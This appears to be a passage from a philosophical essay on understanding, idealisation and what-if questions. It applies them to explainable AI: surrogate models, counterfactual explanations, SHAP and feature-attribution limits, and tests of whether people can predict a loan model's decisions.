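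The manipulationist can agree with all of this, because forecasting is different from answering what-if questions. The biologist can say that the good swimmers would not have taken over if the river had kept to its course, and the doctor can say that his patient would not have developed paresis without syphilis. On Woodward's theory, this is why their explanations are good. The biologist can also say what would probably happen if the next valley flooded. This fits Douglas's view in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that explanations are tools that help us generate new predictions. She thinks philosophers went too far in separating explanation from prediction, though she doesn't want to revive Hempel's view.

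Scriven's examples therefore count against using forecasts to measure understanding, but not against using what-if questions. The answers to such questions may be hard to judge, however, because nobody can rerun the valley's history without the flood.

### Skills instead of abilities

Stuart proposed in 2025 that we identify practical understanding with skills instead of abilities. Sight is an ability, but most people did nothing to acquire it, and someone with slightly sharper eyesight doesn't understand more than you do. Spotting a tumour in an X-ray is a skill, because doctors learn it through deliberate practice and have some control over how they use it.

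On Stuart's account, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it "robustly and successfully" to achieve her goals, and deserves praise for having gained them. The better developed her skills are, the more pragmatic understanding she has, and how developed they are depends partly on how well they still work when her surroundings change. Stuart thinks that understanding an explanation often requires pragmatic understanding too, since grasping an explanation is a skill.

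This supports the earlier judgment about the skipper. After thirty years of practice she has pragmatic understanding of her ferry, though less than someone who could also cope with the new propeller. The chemist may gain some too, if using the oracle well takes practice, but it would mainly be understanding of the oracle and only indirectly of chemistry. Stuart similarly says that in laboratories that use AlphaFold, the program contributes its abilities, the scientists contribute skills for which they are responsible, and the group as a whole has some understanding of how proteins fold.

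The oracle and the lookup table have no understanding on this account, however well they perform, because neither is responsible for anything. Stuart draws the same conclusion about current AI systems, which is part of why he objects to the benchmark that Barman and colleagues proposed. He thinks most AI systems might already be able to draw a broad range of correct counterfactual inferences, depending on how we measure breadth, but that this would be a mere ability. He relies on what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI, that AI systems can't be responsible, without trying to prove it, and admits that it is controversial.

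Kelp's passive agent also fails, because he has no skills and did nothing to earn his knowledge. Stuart's account gives manipulationists a reason to deny that the agent understands everything, where before they had only a conflicting intuition. The account makes less difference to the physicist and the biologist, whose training gave them skills in reasoning about systems they can't forecast.

The responsibility requirement is less convincing than the demand for robust skills. A man who memorized what a machine with ten switches does on each of its 1,024 settings would deserve some praise for his efforts. He still wouldn't know what would happen if somebody rewired a switch, which is a much better reason to doubt that he understands the machine. A woman who woke from an operation with all the abilities of an experienced mechanic could diagnose faults, explain them to the owner and say what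 any change to the engine would do. Stuart allows for a "deviant" kind of understanding that deserves no praise, but only where the task is very easy or the person's skill is routine by the standards around her, and diagnosing engines is neither. Yet most of us would say that she understands engines. How she got her abilities seems to affect only how much credit she deserves for that understanding.

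## Whether a false representation can give understanding

The woman who woke from her operation with a mechanic's abilities presumably also had true beliefs about engines. But suppose another woman believes that a spirit lives in her thermostat and lights the boiler whenever the room gets colder than the number on the dial. She can correctly say what would happen if she turned the dial up, or if somebody left a window open in winter. Many philosophers would deny that she understands her heating, because there is no spirit. They accept a truth condition, under which a person understands something only if her representation of it is true or accurate.

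### The case for a truth condition

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding requires getting the world right. In the paper's example, someone finds their refrigerator dark and warm, sees that it has been unplugged, and thinks they now understand why it stopped working. In fact a short circuit broke it, and somebody unplugged it for fear of fire. The person may still seem to understand that refrigerators need electricity. Grimm replies that this is also a claim about the world, and that being sure of it doesn't make it true.

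Consistency can't replace truth either. Grimm points out that practices such as astrology and voodoo would confirm some very strange connections, and that they might seem just as convincing as science to the people who practise them. If having a consistent story that one can reason with were enough for understanding, a consistent delusion would count as understanding.

What-if questions expose many such mistakes. You would wrongly say that the refrigerator would start working if you plugged it in. The mistake of the woman with the thermostat is harder to expose, because she gets so many answers right. We would have to ask her, for example, what would happen if someone cut the wire between the thermostat and the boiler. She would presumably expect the spirit to light the boiler anyway.

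### Useful falsehoods

De Regt and Catherine Elgin reject the truth condition because so much good science would fail it. The ideal gas model assumes point-sized molecules with no forces between them. No real gas fits this description, yet physicists use the model to understand real gases. Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". Hubert and Malfatti (2023) explain in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that, in her view, scientists expect to replace today's idealisations with other idealisations, so they aren't merely tolerating idealisation for now.

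According to De Regt, scientists often seem to gain understanding from theories and models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional, so either understanding doesn't require truth, or in many cases, and perhaps all, scientists lack the understanding they think they have. He gives up the truth requirement. Denying that scientists have understanding looks particularly unattractive in the case of theories that have since been replaced. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be silly to conclude that she can't understand the collapse.

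Hubert and Malfatti reply that we should distinguish a representation from what people come to believe by using it. A physicist who uses the ideal gas model doesn't believe that molecules are points. She knows which parts of the model to take seriously, so the beliefs she ends up with can all be true.

They say the same about the phlogiston theory, which held that a burning substance releases an invisible material called phlogiston. Chemists now know that the substance combines with oxygen, but it also gives up some of its electrons to the oxygen, so the theory was right that something gets lost. This seems less convincing than the gas example. Only someone who already knows modern chemistry can see that what gets lost is electrons, and she doesn't need the phlogiston theory. If eighteenth-century chemists understood anything about burning, it was probably because the theory led them to other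 truths, such as that burning and rusting are the same kind of change.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false parts of an idealisation are merely convenient, and that only the true parts have value for understanding. Ignoring the forces between molecules makes the calculations easier, but it also reflects the fact that these forces make very little difference to the pressure of a thin gas. A physicist who knows this can answer a what-if question by saying that the pressure would be almost the same without the forces. She also knows to stop using the model when the gas is compressed enough that the forces matter much more.

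### Success without truth

Anyone who gives up the truth condition needs another way to rule out delusions. One option is to require success, so that a theory gives understanding if people can use it to achieve their goals. De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, argue that only scientific success should count. Their example is Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and promoted his own theory of heredity in the Soviet Union. In the mid-twentieth century, people who applied his theory had far more social success there than Darwinian geneticists, whom the authorities imprisoned and in some cases killed. De Regt and Gijsbers say it would be perverse to conclude that Lysenko's theory gave more understanding than Darwin's.

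Søndergaard shows that this restriction is too weak. He imagines a scientist called Cindy who believes in fairies and tries to base her research on them. She is also so careless that she mixes up words, picks up a telescope when she wants a microscope and makes serious errors in her calculations. By luck, she makes an extraordinary discovery every time. Her success is entirely scientific, but nobody would say that believing in fairies helps her understand the world.

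According to Søndergaard, the success of Lysenko's followers and of Cindy has nothing to do with the content of their theories. Lysenko's followers owed their success to the government, and Cindy owes hers to luck. Søndergaard thinks we would be much more willing to say that Lysenko's ideas gave people understanding if they had greatly increased crop yields, as Lysenko claimed they would. Søndergaard therefore requires reliable success in a range of situations, including counterfactual ones. Cindy doesn't meet this requirement, because she would have discovered nothing if she had picked up the right instrument. De Regt and Gijsbers also require reliability, and compare a lucky scientist to someone who looks at a stopped clock at exactly the time it shows.

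This requirement achieves some of what the truth condition was meant to achieve. If a theory's content keeps leading people to the right answers under many different conditions, the theory is very probably right about at least some of what those answers depend on.

### Accuracy and ability

Jonathan Kvanvig and others take a position in between, holding that only the central beliefs have to be true. Someone can understand the French Revolution despite having a few dates wrong, but not if she thinks the king started it to get rid of the nobility. This view handles small mistakes well but idealisations less well, because idealisations are often central. Elgin points out that the ideal gas law, for example, is at the core of thermodynamics.

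Wilkenfeld proposed in 2017 that accuracy and ability are separate dimensions of understanding, and that a person can do well on one and badly on the other. How much each matters depends on the context. This explains why an idealised model can give someone better understanding than a more accurate one that she can hardly use. It also explains why the woman with the thermostat seems to understand something about her heating, but less than a neighbour who gives the same answers and knows about the wire.

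Wilkenfeld's main reason for counting accuracy separately is a case from astronomy. Seen from the earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards for a few weeks. Ptolemy's followers explained this by having Mars move on a small circle whose centre goes round the earth on a larger one. Copernicus said that the earth and Mars both go round the sun and that the earth overtakes Mars. At first his model's predictions were worse than the Ptolemaic ones, and the model had few other uses in the sixteenth century. If ability were all that mattered, Ptolemy's followers would have understood the backward motion better than Copernicus did, which Wilkenfeld finds hard to believe.

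Søndergaard thinks understanding depends only on ability, so accuracy improves it only by making a representation more usable. Suppose your car won't start because the battery is flat, but you think it is out of fuel and fill the tank. Your false belief has made you worse at dealing with the car. He adds that truths that are no use to anyone don't improve understanding at all. If your daughter is four, her age to the seventh power is 16,384, but learning this won't help you understand her. He also considers his view simpler, because if accuracy and usability each improve understanding in their own right, it isn't clear what they have in common or why beautiful language shouldn't count too.

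His first reply is that Copernicus perhaps didn't understand the planets better at the time, since Copernicus couldn't answer many questions and often made wrong predictions. De Regt and Gijsbers say the same. Another of his replies is that a more accurate theory is likely to become more usable later. This reply is awkward because it makes what Copernicus understood depend partly on what other people later did with his theory.

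What-if questions suggest a better answer. Suppose the earth stopped in its orbit while Mars kept moving. Copernicus could say that Mars would no longer appear to move backwards, because the earth would no longer overtake it. A follower of Ptolemy thought the earth was already still, so he would have expected Mars to still appear to move backwards at times. Copernicus was less precise about where Mars would be next month, but he was right about what its backward motion depends on. Søndergaard could therefore agree with Wilkenfeld about Copernicus and still deny that accuracy is a separate dimension, as long as he counts answering such questions as a use. He probably would, since the interests he has in mind include intellectual ones.

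### Surrogate models

The same dispute arises over surrogate models, which are simple models that people build to imitate opaque ones. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to give loan applicants a score from 0 to 100. Nobody can follow how the network works, so the bank's analysts look for a simple formula that gives similar scores. They come up with

g = 10 + income − 5 × missed payments,

where g is the surrogate's score and income is in thousands of pounds a year. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed one payment gets 45. If f is the network's score, the analysts want g to be close to f. Other surrogates are short lists of rules or decision trees, which are flow charts that lead from a few questions to an answer.

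The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the network perfectly could replace it. She recommends using simple models from the start when the stakes are high.

Páez accepts that surrogates are false but draws a different conclusion. His argument is roughly this:

1. An explanation, in the sense that philosophers of science have traditionally given the word, must be true.
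2. Nobody can give a true explanation of why an opaque model made a particular decision.
3. People can still come to understand the model by using something that isn't strictly true, such as a surrogate.
4. Researchers should therefore aim to produce understanding instead of explanations.

He compares surrogates to metro maps, which distort the distances between stations but have to show the right lines and crossings. Borrowing a phrase from Elgin, he says a surrogate only has to be "true enough" for its purpose. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, adds that we should judge whether someone understands a system by her success in using it. She might show this by reasoning about changed cases, or by fixing, improving or gaming the system. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also propose defining understanding in this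 field by what people can do.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher reject the second premise, arguing that making an explanation more complicated doesn't stop it from being an explanation. We could list every weight in the network together with the applicant's details, and the score would follow from the list as a conclusion follows from Hempel's laws and conditions. Páez objects that a list of weights isn't a law, because it describes only one artefact. He also says nobody can check the list, since many different sets of weights would make equally good predictions.

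The first objection is fair if we insist on Hempel's account. The second is mistaken, because anyone who has the file can read the weights this network actually uses, even if others might have worked just as well. So a true account of the decision exists, but nobody could follow it. Räz (2024) describes the problem better in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, where he says that an explanation has to be true, at least to some extent, and also graspable, and that each requirement makes the other harder to meet. This still supports Páez's advice, because people who want to understand the network will need something simpler than the whole truth about it.

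However, they may not need the network. Páez's example of a surrogate is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues published in 2015. But that list makes its own predictions about patients, and did so about as well as one standard kind of opaque model, so it is a better example of what Rudin recommends. Räz agrees that we should prefer simple models if they perform as well as opaque ones, and cites evidence that they often do on tabular data. He notes that choosing simple models where they perform worse means giving up some truth of another kind, because they capture the facts about patients or borrowers less well.

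Páez relies on a measure of understanding from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who keep the truth condition. They hold that someone fails to understand to the extent that their what-if conclusions are false. Páez doubts that they can insist on this, because there are many counterfactuals that nobody can check. Nobody can return the flooded valley to its earlier state, for example, but the analysts can test the bank's network. To find out what score an applicant would have received with another £10,000 a year, they can change the income and run the network again. So even if we accept a false surrogate, we can still require its what-if answers to be true.

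### Idealisation or deception

Some critics think surrogates merely rationalise a network's decisions. A manager who turns down a candidate on a whim may later come up with a sensible reason, and a surrogate might similarly give a plausible story about a decision the network reached in a completely different way. The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that a surrogate can help people understand a network without matching it perfectly or computing its answers in a similar way. Scientists learn about gases from models that differ from gases in many respects, and he thinks we can learn about networks from surrogates in the same way.

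This shows that false surrogates can be good, but not which ones are. Sullivan (2024) takes up this question in *SIDEs*. She points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, so a surrogate's falsity is not a sufficient objection to it. We still need to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

Suppose the bank's network does not use income and instead lowers the scores of people in certain postcodes. People in those postcodes mostly earn less, so a surrogate that uses only income gives nearly the same scores for nearly all past applicants. An applicant who reads it will think that a pay rise would help her, but if she gets one and doesn't move, the network will give her the same score as before. The surrogate is deceptive, and comparing it with the network's past decisions would probably not reveal this. The analysts would have to change income and postcode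 separately, including in combinations that few real applicants have. Like Søndergaard's reliability requirement in Cindy's case, this counterfactual test shows whether the surrogate succeeds because of what it contains or because of how things happen to be.

Users of the surrogate also have to know where it fails. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom Páez quotes, warn that a local approximation is at worst misleading if its users don't understand its limitations. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas model fails, but an applicant who receives a formula from her bank doesn't know when the formula does. Räz says that a simplified explanation may mislead laypeople if we don't tell them how it departs from the full one, but that describing every departure may overload them with the information we were trying to spare them. He suggests having an expert guide them, although this costs more.

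### Stating the range

A person can often say where a representation works without describing all its errors. Asha's pendulum formula gives a period within 1 per cent of the correct one as long as the bob swings no more than about 22 degrees to either side. She can use this rule without knowing the more complicated formula for large swings.

The bank could do something similar for its surrogate. It would have to state which features people may change and how far, and how big an error to expect. For example:

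*For incomes between £20,000 and £50,000 and up to three missed payments, with everything else on the form unchanged, this formula is within 3 points of the network's score.*

In symbols, |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every application x in the range, where ε is the largest error, here 3 points.

A what-if question involves two scores, one before the change and one after, and the surrogate could be wrong about both. Its error in the difference between them can therefore be as large as 2ε, or 6 points. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and asks what would happen if she earned £40,000. The surrogate's score goes up by 10, so the network's must go up by between 4 and 16, and she can be sure that the extra income would raise her score. If she asks about £34,000 instead, the surrogate's score goes up by 4, but the network's could change by anything from −2 to 10, so she can't be sure that her score would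 rise. And if the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50, she can't be sure from a surrogate score of 52 that she would get the loan.

The analysts usually can't check every application in the range, but they can test a random sample. If they test 300 and find no error above 3 points, they can be 95 per cent confident that larger errors occur in fewer than 1 per cent of applications. If 1 per cent or more had such errors, the chance of finding none in the sample would be below 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The analysts should sample from the whole range, not from past applicants, for the reason given in the discussion of postcodes. They should report the result as a percentage instead of claiming that the surrogate never goes wrong.

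The statement also has to specify what kinds of change it covers. The bank's statement covers changes to two numbers on an application form. It doesn't cover retraining the network on new data or altering some of its weights, and a surrogate that passes the test perfectly might still be useless for predicting the effects of those changes. Páez thinks that seeing how outputs vary with inputs isn't genuine counterfactual reasoning, which he says requires knowledge of how the model works. This seems too strict, since the applicant now has a correct and fairly general idea of what her score depends on. But she is a little like the woman with the thermostat, who is right about the dial and the window but wrong about the wire.

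## Which what-if questions matter for a machine-learning model

People can ask three kinds of what-if question about a model: what it would do with a different input, what it would do if somebody altered one of the values it computes on the way to its output, and what it would do if its developers had trained it differently. Someone can be very good at answering one kind and hopeless at the others. For example, a loan applicant may know exactly what would raise the score a bank's network gives her but have no idea how retraining the network would change it.

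### Inputs, internal values and training

Suppose a model approves anyone who earns at least £40,000 and has never missed a payment, but requires £60,000 after any missed payment. In thousands of pounds, it approves an applicant if

income ≥ 40 and missed payments = 0, or income ≥ 60.

Someone who knows this rule can answer every question about the inputs but can't tell how the program applies it. One version might work out the required income, which is 40 or 60 depending on the applicant's record, and then compare the applicant's income with it. Another might check for an income of 60 and, separately, for an income of 40 with a clean record, and approve anyone who passes either check. Both versions make the same decision about every applicant. But switching off the check for an income of 60 would make the second version refuse people who earn 70 and have missed a payment, whereas the first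 version has no such check.

The rule also doesn't show how different training would have changed it. The bank may have trained the model on repayment records, in which people who had missed a payment mostly repaid only if they earned at least 60. Or it may have trained it on the decisions of its old loan officers, who distrusted anyone with a missed payment. If those officers had been more lenient, a model trained on their decisions would have learned a different rule, while one trained on repayments might not have.

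People can also know how changing a model's training would affect it without knowing much about how changing its inputs would. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training sets of mainly light-skinned faces, and more representative sets made it much smaller. Somebody who knew this could predict the effect of a more representative training set, but not whether a particular system would still recognise a particular woman if she put on glasses.

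In principle, anyone who knew all of a model's internal values and could carry out the whole calculation could work out the output for any input. Nobody can do this with an opaque system. An engineer who knows what a few of the values do can predict the effect of changing them, but not necessarily the effect of changing the input.

### Counterfactual explanations

Most explanations given to people affected by a model are about its inputs. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by naming a change to the input that would have changed the output. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan because she earns £30,000, but would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without needing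 to know how the model works.

Many different changes would usually have led to a better decision, so they look for the smallest. Let x be the applicant's actual details, x′ the changed details, f(x′) the model's score for them and y′ the score she wants. They choose the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the two sets of details and λ determines how much it matters if the new score misses the target. They raise λ until the score is close enough. To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, and add up the results.

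The choice of distance can determine which reason an applicant hears. Suppose the invented model refuses someone who earns 45 and has missed one payment. She would have got the loan with an income of 60 or with a clean record, so an explanation based on either would be true. If incomes typically vary by 10 and missed payments by 1, the extra income is a distance of 15/10 = 1.5 and the clean record a distance of 1, so she hears about the missed payment. If incomes typically vary by 20, the extra income is a distance of only 0.75, so she hears about her income instead.

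Wachter and colleagues found similar trouble when they applied the method to real data. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what would have given each student an average score. At first the search gave students impossible races such as 0.3, because the data coded race as 0 or 1 but nothing restricted the search to those values. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the explanations for Black students always changed their race to white, which revealed that the network was using race. The explanations for white students didn't change their race, but this doesn't show that race was irrelevant to their scores, since a counterfactual explanation describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

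### Testing what a reader can work out

A counterfactual explanation answers one what-if question, while a counterfactual test checks whether any kind of explanation leads people to correct answers about changed cases. A counterfactual explanation can therefore be true and still fail the test.

Suppose the invented model refuses an applicant who earns 35 and has never missed a payment. The bank truthfully tells her that 40 would have been enough. She naturally concludes that the bank lends to anyone who earns 40, and we ask her about four other people:

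| Income | Missed payments | Her prediction | The model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 45 | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| 45 | 1 | Approve | Refuse |
| 65 | 1 | Approve | Approve |

She is wrong only about the person who earns 45 and has missed a payment. As with the postcodes, a test based on the bank's past applicants could easily miss this error. If only one in fifty of them had a missed payment and an income between 40 and 60, she would get 98 per cent right.

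### Scores of local importance

Another common way to explain a decision is feature attribution, which scores each feature by how much it mattered. The simplest attributions are local, meaning they measure how much the output changes when one feature changes slightly.

For the applicant who earns 35, an extra 5 would change the decision. A missed payment would make no difference, because the model refuses her anyway. So income gets all the importance. These scores are correct about her, but anyone who concludes from them that the model ignores missed payments will make the same mistake about the person who earns 45.

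The size of the change also matters. Raising her income by 1 would not get her the loan, so a method that tries only very small changes will give income no importance either. Wachter and colleagues compare this to a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing north is enough if the driver is going to the end of the street, but on a longer trip the road that starts out northwards may double back. They also give an example in which a person's score follows a wavy curve and she wants a score of −10 or below. If she relied on a straight line that closely fits the curve at her current position, she would move to −2.5, where her actual score would be 91.5.

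Other methods compare the case with a baseline, which consists of one or more reference cases. The best known, SHAP, switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages the change that each switch makes. Take as the baseline someone who earns 50 and has missed one payment, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. For our applicant, who earns 35 and has a clean record, the changes are:

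| Order of switching | Change from income | Change from payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then record | 0 | 0 |
| Record, then income | −1 | +1 |
| Average | −½ | +½ |

If we switch the payment record before the income, the intermediate person earns 50 and has a clean record, and the model would approve them. So our applicant's clean record gets a score of +½. The model would have refused her with or without a missed payment, but from that score she might reasonably think that her clean record helped and that a missed payment would have made things worse. With the same model and applicant, but a baseline person who earned 70 and had never missed a payment, her income would have scored −1 and her record 0.

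### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

The trouble isn't peculiar to this example. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about attribution methods with two properties:

1. The method is complete: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output on the baseline. In the SHAP example, −½ and +½ add up to 0, because the model refuses both people.
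2. The method is linear: if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

SHAP has both properties, and so does another popular method called Integrated Gradients.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes we are asking about. Second, the model comes from a rich enough family. Whatever the model does inside that range, the family must include models that do the same there and follow various piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption.

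A model that uses only income shows the problem with these assumptions. Because the method is complete, income's score must equal the applicant's output minus the baseline average. If two models both give 50 to an applicant who earns 35, and both average 40 on the baseline, income scores +10 in both. But near 35, one model's output might rise with income while the other's falls, provided their outputs at other incomes keep the averages equal. The applicant therefore can't tell from a score of +10 whether a pay rise would help.

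Bilodeau and colleagues prove that something similar can happen for any two kinds of behaviour a person wants to tell apart. Suppose she uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Let her specificity be the chance that she correctly recognises a rising model, and her sensitivity the chance that she correctly recognises a falling one, each for the model on which she does worst. Then

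specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which is as good as the theorem allows. Yet in a study of cancer trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers inferred from scores close to zero that certain rules about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival results, an inference that isn't safe in general.

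But the theorem is about the worst case. If someone's method of reading attributions worked for 99 models in 100 and always failed on the other one, the theorem would still apply to it. The theorem also doesn't cover people who know something about the model besides the attribution. Someone who knows that the model is linear, for example, can usually work out its behaviour from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at more typical cases. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether changing it would make much difference. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods sometimes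 did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These results suggest that the problem identified by the theorem also affects ordinary models, at least for these two tasks.

For small enough changes, the slope of the output reliably shows whether a feature makes a difference. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing any of ten features by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The check gives no false positives and finds over 90 per cent of real effects. But this guarantee requires a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the invented loan model has no such limit because it jumps from refusal to approval at 40. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features. And someone who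 gets her answers this way, like the person who reruns a network on a changed photograph, may be right every time without knowing why.

### General rules and depth

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that what such a person lacks is a general rule. On his account, which he takes from Woodward, an explanation must include a rule that gives the right output for the actual case and for at least one changed case with a different output. A single counterfactual is helpful only if it suggests such a rule. If we hear that a window would have survived a slower baseball, we infer that glass breaks above a certain speed. If we hear that it would have survived if the earth had been much heavier, most of us infer nothing. (The ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching the window.)

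The loan applicant infers the wrong rule. Buijsman warns that this can easily happen, especially with models as complicated as neural networks. It can also happen when a program supplies limited rules. One program he discusses might report that a model refuses clerks under 26 who earn 800 and have no car, and would approve them if they earned more than 900. A reader can't tell from this whether the model would approve such a clerk who earned 850.

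Buijsman holds that a rule gives a deeper explanation if it answers more what-if questions correctly, so breadth and accuracy both count. "People who have never missed a payment need 40" is accurate but narrow, while "Everyone needs 40" is broader but less accurate. The full rule is better than either because it covers everyone without losing accuracy.

Buijsman also thinks rules should use abstract terms. If someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, it is better to say that it pecked because the light was red than because it was scarlet, since "red" also covers crimson. A table of every possible image and its label would be perfectly accurate but a poor explanation, partly because it would describe the colours of pixels rather than anything people recognise. But a rule can be too abstract. "It pecked because it saw something red, or got food, or felt a tickle on the chin" covers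 more cases than "red" does, but most of them have nothing to do with this peck. So he also wants explanations to leave out whatever is irrelevant to the case.

More controversially, he counts a rule as broader if it applies to several models. One image classifier recognised a fish called the tench by the fingers around it, because anglers like to pose with their catch. Fingers went with tench in the training pictures, so relying on them was an easy way to be accurate. The same kind of explanation applies to a hiring program that rejects women because the company's past employees were mostly men. Such an explanation concerns changes to the training data, so it is valuable to someone about to collect that data. But a rejected candidate who wants to know what would have happened with a different CV may learn very little from it. It therefore seems better to measure depth separately for each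 kind of change than to combine them in one total.

### When counterfactual explanations give causal understanding

A counterfactual explanation may not give the whole rule, but it might still identify what caused a decision. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, investigates this using Woodward's notion of causation. In Baron's version, a feature is a cause of the output if some change to it, with the other features fixed, would change the output. Several features can also be a cause together if changing them all at once would change the output.

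Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always give some causal information, because the change they name would have made a difference. Searching for the smallest change helps by excluding changes that make no difference. If an applicant needed only a higher income to be approved, changing both her income and her address would be more than necessary.

But the same search can leave causes out. Baron imagines an applicant called Alex who suspects that the bank refused him because of his race. A dishonest bank could choose its measure of distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income. Its explanations would all be true, but none would mention race, so Alex couldn't rely on them to decide whether to contest the refusal.

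Baron suggests giving people two lists. One would be guaranteed to contain every cause of the decision, including features that matter only in combination. The other would contain the changes most practical for the applicant. He admits nobody has shown that computers could produce the complete list in a reasonable time. The number of combinations doubles with every extra feature, and each feature may have many values.

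His definition also needs a small correction. As it stands, shoe size would count as part of a cause of a refusal, because changing shoe size and income together would change the decision. We should count a combination of features as a cause only if changing a smaller part of it would not have been enough to change the decision.

Even then, a complete list of what caused one decision may not be enough to predict others. For the applicant who earns 35 and has a clean record, income is the only cause of the refusal. Missed payments are not on her list, so she could still wrongly predict the decision for the person who earns 45. Baron proposes extending the check to all of a model's decisions, which would show that missed payments matter to some applicants. She would still need Buijsman's general rule to know how they matter.

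### Causes or mathematics?

Buijsman has since come to think that machine-learning models don't strictly have causes and effects. When a computer runs a model, one electrical event causes another, but the same model could run on a different computer. If a fault made the computer print the wrong answer, we would blame the computer, not the model. In his 2026 chapter, Buijsman concludes that a model is an abstract mathematical object, and that explaining its outputs is more like explaining a mathematical fact than explaining why a window broke.

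What-if questions still make sense on this view, because the output depends on the input, the internal values and the training even if none of them strictly causes it. Some mathematical what-if questions are puzzling, such as what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Questions about models are usually easier, since we can run the model on the new input or retrain it on the new data.

It is harder to say why we explain outputs by inputs and not the other way round. Causes explain their effects, but mathematical dependence often seems to run in both directions. We can reason from an income to a decision, or from the decision an applicant wants to the nearest income that would produce it. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model must have the training data before it can train the model, and the input before it can compute the output. He accepts that this bases the direction of explanation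 on causal processes in the computer, so his view is closer to the causal one than it first appears.

The mathematical view allows for explanations that the causal one handles badly. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that a model can't satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. If more women than men carry a disease, for example, a test for carriers has to be unfair to one sex by at least one of these definitions. This explains why developers who make a model fairer in one way often make it less fair in another, and no change to the model's inputs, internal values or training would remove the conflict. To see what the conflict depends on, we have to ask a different what-if question: what would happen if men and women were equally likely to be carriers?

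For most tests, though, it doesn't matter whether the dependence is causal. If someone predicts that an applicant with an income of 45 and a missed payment would get the loan, running the model will show that the prediction is wrong either way.

### Different people need different abilities

Few people need to answer all of these questions. Speith, Crook and their colleagues, whose proposal to define understanding by what people can do came up in connection with surrogates, argue that different people need different abilities. They see this flexibility as an advantage of their approach, along with the fact that researchers can measure abilities in experiments. So the questions in a test should depend on what the person wants to do. For the loan model, they might be:

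| Person | Aim | What-if question |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Get a loan next year | What if I earned more? |
| Applicant who suspects discrimination | Contest a refusal | What if my race were different, alone or along with other features? |
| Engineer | Repair the program without retraining it | What if I changed this internal value? |
| Head of lending | Choose data for the next model | What if we left out the old officers' decisions? |

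On this approach, an explanation can be good for one person and bad for another. If the bank tells an engineer only that an applicant needed to earn another £5,000, he will learn almost nothing about how to repair the program, though that may be all the applicant needs to know. But a tester checking whether the explanation is good enough for the applicant has to consider what else might change before she applies again. If she gets a raise to £40,000 but misses a payment, the bank will refuse her again.

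## Testing explanations by asking people to predict the model

Asking the refused applicant to predict the model's decisions about four other people was a small version of an experiment that computer scientists run on real explanations. They measure what they call simulatability by showing people explanations of a model and then testing how well those people, the simulators, can predict its outputs.

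Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called for rigorous experiments because researchers were often just assuming that certain models were easy to understand. They describe the usual standard as "you'll know it when you see it". Two of the designs they suggested are:

- **Forward simulation:** people receive an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output.
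- **Counterfactual simulation:** people receive an explanation, an input and the model's output, and say what would have to change to produce a different output.

The invented loan model refuses an applicant who earns £45,000 and has missed a payment, because the missed payment raises the income she needs from £40,000 to £60,000. In counterfactual simulation, we ask people what would have got her the loan. "Earning £60,000" and "a clean record" are both correct, but people might suggest other changes that somebody would have to check. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use a version that is easier to run with many people. They edit the input themselves and ask people what the model would do. For the loan model, the question could be whether it would lend to her if she earned £50,000.

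In both designs, people have to predict what the model will do, even when it makes a mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend these simplified tasks when it is hard to test explanations in real work, for example by checking whether they help doctors diagnose patients.

### Ruling out other reasons for a good score

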